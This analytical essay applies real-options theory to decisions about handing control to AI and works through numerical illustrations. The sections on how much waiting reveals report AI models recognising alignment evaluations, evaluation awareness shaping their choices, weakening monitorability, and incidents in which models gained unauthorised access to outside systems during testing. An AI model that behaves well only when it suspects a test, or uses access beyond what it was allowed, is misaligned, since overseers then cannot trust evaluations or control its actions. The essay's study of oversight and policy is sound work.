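Shareholders receive a project's gains and bear its losses, so it makes sense for them to compare the two. But a company that hands important decisions to AI may keep much of the gain while most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose it receives 10% of the total benefit and bears 1% of the total harm. Its own ratio of benefit to harm is then ten times society's, so if it requires a multiple of 2 for itself, it will go ahead even when the benefit to society is only a fifth of the harm.

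The hardest difference to deal with is that there may be no single decision to apply a multiple to, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that once AI can generate decisions cheaply and continuously, institutions have strong incentives to route more and more tasks and judgments through it.

A hospital might let an AI system schedule its surgeries. While it still employs people who can do the scheduling, it can take the job back the following week, so the irreversible loss from this step is close to zero, and doubling it makes little difference. A year later the hospital does the same with ordering drugs, and then with deciding who gets treated first. Eventually the people who could take over have left, even though each step would have passed a test with a multiple of 2, or even 20.

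In principle, the hospital could assign each step its share of the eventual loss. If each of 100 steps is equally likely to be the one that makes the change irreversible, each should carry 1% of that loss. A manager who sees only one department is unlikely to do that calculation. It may be more practical to look for steps that destroy the means of reversal, such as dismissing the last people who know the job, and to demand a premium for those. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* contains a related theorem that layered limits on AI systems' authority can prevent a transfer of control without perfect predictions of how the systems will behave.

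### A worked illustration

Invented numbers can still show what the right multiple would depend on. Suppose a government could permanently hand over a set of decisions. There is a 90% chance that the AI systems would prove trustworthy, in which case the handover would bring a gain of 100. Otherwise it would bring a loss of 300. The expected gain V is 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the expected irreversible loss I is 0.1 × 300 = 30, so V/I is 3. Handing over now is worth

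V − I = 90 − 30 = 60

The government could wait once before deciding. Waiting keeps a share w of both the gain and the loss, since both would come later or might not come at all. It also reveals a share s of the bad cases in time to call off the handover, and it never produces a false alarm. The government would then hand over in all of the good cases but only in the bad cases it had failed to detect:

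value of waiting = w × [V − (1 − s) × I]

If w is 0.95 and s is 0.5, this is 0.95 × (90 − 15) = 71.25, so the government should wait.

Handing over now is better only if

V − I > w × [V − (1 − s) × I]

Moving the V terms to the left and the I terms to the right gives V × (1 − w) > I × [1 − w(1 − s)], and therefore

V/I > [1 − w(1 − s)] / (1 − w)

The right-hand side is the option multiple for this decision, which can also be written as 1 + ws/(1 − w). The premium is thus the share of the expected loss that waiting would avoid, ws, divided by the share of the gain that waiting would give up, 1 − w.

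| Share of value kept by waiting (w) | All bad cases revealed (s = 1) | Half revealed (s = 0.5) | A tenth revealed (s = 0.1) | None revealed (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |

A multiple of 2 is right if waiting loses half of the value and reveals every bad case, if it loses 20% and reveals a quarter of them, or if it loses 5% and reveals one in nineteen. Every entry in the table assumes that the handover is completely irreversible, so irreversibility is not a reason to choose 2 over the other values.

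The table also limits what the corporate evidence can prove about a premium of zero. If waiting would reveal nothing, zero is correct.

Waiting is not always the safer error, either. When w is 0.95, a wait that reveals nothing lowers the value of the example by 3, from 60 to 57, whereas skipping a wait that would have revealed everything forgoes 25.5. When w is 0.8, the loss from either mistake is 12.

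If the government can wait more than once, with the same w and s each time, the threshold stays the same but V/I rises after each wait that passes without a warning. With s at 0.5, each such wait halves the remaining expected loss, so V/I rises from 3 to 6 and then to 12. With w at 0.95, the threshold is 10.5, so the government should wait twice and then hand over control. In practice, the first round of testing will probably catch the bad cases that are easiest to detect, so later rounds will reveal less.

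False alarms can lower the multiple sharply. With w at 0.95 and s at 0.5, it drops from 10.5 to 3.6 if warnings also permanently stop 10% of the handovers that would have gone well, because waiting then gives up a good part of the gain.

This calculation uses only expected values. *Metis AI* argues that standard expected-value optimisation undervalues keeping options open because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. That criticism is fair for an AI system that never considers waiting, but a system that included waiting among its possible actions could compare expected values and still be properly cautious.

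### How much waiting would reveal

Nobody can measure s for a handover that hasn't happened. The closest evidence is how well people can detect dangerous tendencies in current AI models, and it is not very encouraging.

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples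 that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capabilities are a poor reason to expect much from waiting, since capabilities will grow in the meantime. A better reason would be that tests can tell a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one, but the reviewers doubted that they can.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if the company knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. In the illustration, s should therefore give more weight to the bad cases that would do the most harm. If a test catches nine minor problems and misses one serious one, s should be below 90%.

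Tests may miss serious problems partly because models increasingly recognise them as tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspected tests this often, and behaved well only when it did, would pass nearly all of them.

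A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't alone show that it would behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which counts transcripts in which a model's internal processing treats the situation as a test and this shapes a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, one can't tell how far to discount a good test result.

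Detection may also get worse over time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties of AI systems that let monitors catch bad behaviour, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the usual option model, a firm waiting for news about the price of widgets can read the price as easily later as it can now. People waiting for news about AI might collect more evidence each year but be able to trust less of it.

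Waiting is worth less when detection is poor. If waiting reveals only 5% of the bad cases in the illustration, it is worth 0.95 × (90 − 28.5) = 58.4, slightly less than the 60 from acting immediately. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* similarly concludes that, for firms with noisy information, greater uncertainty can under some conditions make it better to commit than to stay flexible. This result is uncomfortable for AI, because bad tests weaken the case for delay without making the handover any safer. The estimate of 60 also depends on the same doubtful knowledge of the odds.

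However, the government can also pay for better tests. *Missed Opportunities*, a paper from Victoria University of Wellington, distinguishes generic information, which a firm can observe for free, from project-specific information, which it gets only by paying for an evaluation. News about AI incidents elsewhere would be generic. Evidence about whether a particular system would stay trustworthy once nobody could overrule it would be specific to that system, and people could wait a long time without getting it.

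Suppose better tests would reveal 90% of the bad cases after one wait. The decision would then be worth 0.95 × (90 − 3) = 82.65. The tests add 11.4 of that value if waiting alone would reveal half of the bad cases, and 22.65 if it would reveal only 5%. So the less people can learn by waiting alone, the more the tests are worth, provided they work. Tests could fail for the same reason that ordinary monitoring does if models recognise them.

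A series of security incidents shows that waiting may not reveal a problem unless someone searches for it. During evaluations of their hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months without anyone noticing it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incident as severe. The wider search is reassuring, though Claude might share the blind spots of the models it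 reviews.

Warnings also have to arrive in time. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI systems that can automate AI research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If outsiders can reach that conclusion only about four months later, a wait shorter than that may not be much use to them.

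They may also see less than the company does. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A company and a legislature could therefore wait equally long and face quite different values of s.

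Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. On this view, it is too early to put a number on s, which seems right to me given the current evidence.

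### What waiting would cost

At a discount rate of 5%, a one-year delay gives a w of 0.95. A w of 0.8 corresponds to a delay of about four and a half years, or to a one-year delay with a 16% chance that the opportunity disappears. As with Golden Rice, delay can also do irreversible harm. For example, patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI systems with more authority would have found sooner.

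Rivals weaken the case for waiting, and the usual models of competition leave out one way they can do so with AI. A firm that waits and loses a market to a rival at least avoids the cost of the factory. But if a government waits while a rival government cedes control to AI and this goes badly, the harm may fall on everyone.

Return to the illustration and suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival hands over during the wait, taking the whole gain and leaving the first government exposed to the whole expected loss. Ignore discounting, and let waiting reveal half of the bad cases. Waiting is now worth

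0.8 × (90 − 15) − 0.2 × 30 = 54

which is less than 60, so the government should hand over at once. The multiple has fallen from 3 to 2. If waiting would reveal only a tenth of the bad cases, it falls to 0.4, and the government would go ahead even if it expected twice as much harm as benefit. It would rather risk the harm with a chance of the gain than risk the harm alone.

If the rivals could reliably agree to wait a year, w would return to 0.95, and the benefits of handing over control would have to be 10.5 times the expected loss, rather than the 2 times required when a government acts alone. The odds and the irreversibility of the handover would be the same in both cases.

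AI companies already face a milder version of this problem when they decide how fast to develop new models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows an argument between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complains, among other things, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and argues that a company influences the rest of the industry much more when it is at the frontier. In terms of the illustration, Amodei thinks a company that stops alone has a low w.

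ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year, although Amodei has called for a slowdown. A company would behave this way if it thought waiting was worthwhile for everyone together but too harmful to itself, or if it simply wanted to win. Short pauses seem feasible, however. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents.

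### Option value as a reason to delay regulation

Opponents of new AI laws use the same theory to reach a different conclusion. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A law passed too early may get the rules wrong, so when technology moves faster than legislation, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

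The argument is sound within limits, but it assumes that passing a law is the irreversible act and that regulators can deal with the technology later. Either could be harder to undo, depending on the law and the technology.

Legislatures can repeal laws, though often slowly. If a bad law does the same amount of harm every year and takes five years to repeal, then at a discount rate of 5% it does about 22% as much harm as a permanent one. An expiry date could reduce the harm further. Some effects would outlast the law, such as firms' spending on compliance or a company's move abroad, and firms that had profited from the law might fight its repeal. But people would still have the power to repeal it, whereas ceding control to AI would take away their power to reverse that decision.

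Rinehart expects critics to reply that the risks are too high to wait, and answers that regulators already have plenty of tools. The federal government has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and agencies can protect consumers and recall products. On existential risks, Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention.

This is a reasonable answer for ordinary harms. An agency that finds a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice can order the company to fix it. For a loss of control, detection helps only if it comes early enough and somebody can still act on it. METR's and AISI's doubts about current tests are therefore a problem for Rinehart's argument, which depends on a fairly high s. An agency also can't recall a system it has come to depend on for its own decisions.

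Rinehart acknowledges that regulators' option to wait creates regulatory uncertainty for companies. The theory that gives regulators a reason to wait also gives companies facing this uncertainty a reason to postpone investments they can't reverse.

The kind of rule matters more than whether there is one. A requirement to report incidents or admit outside evaluators would help people learn more while they wait. A requirement to keep staff who can take over from an AI system would keep its deployment reversible. Both would slightly reduce regulators' flexibility while preserving much of everyone else's. A broad ban could prevent people from learning about harms that appear only in use, so option value gives a better reason for delaying a ban than for delaying a reporting rule.

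### What the corporate figure can still do

Corporate hurdle rates are most useful for AI projects that resemble the investments the rates were designed for. Suppose a company wants an AI system to handle its invoices. The company spends $1 million on integration, which it can't recover, and expects to replace the system after three years. It keeps enough trained staff to go back to the old method.

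At the 11.5% hurdle rate of firms that count all their overhead, the system must save about $413,000 a year. Those savings are worth $1.056 million at a cost of capital of 8.43%, so the company is requiring a margin of about 6%. If managers approve the system with a smaller margin while rejecting new delivery vans that offer more, they are probably making an exception for AI, and someone should ask them why. The comparison can reveal that inconsistency, though it can't show that 6% is the right margin.

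The check stops working once the company gives up its ability to reverse the decision. If it dismisses the staff who understood the invoices, it should add the expected cost of hiring and training replacements to the $1 million. It can still estimate that cost in the ordinary way, because other people know how to process invoices and it can find out what they charge. But if a handover leaves nobody with the ability or the authority to take the work back, the company has no replacement cost to look up and therefore no figure to which it can apply a hurdle rate.
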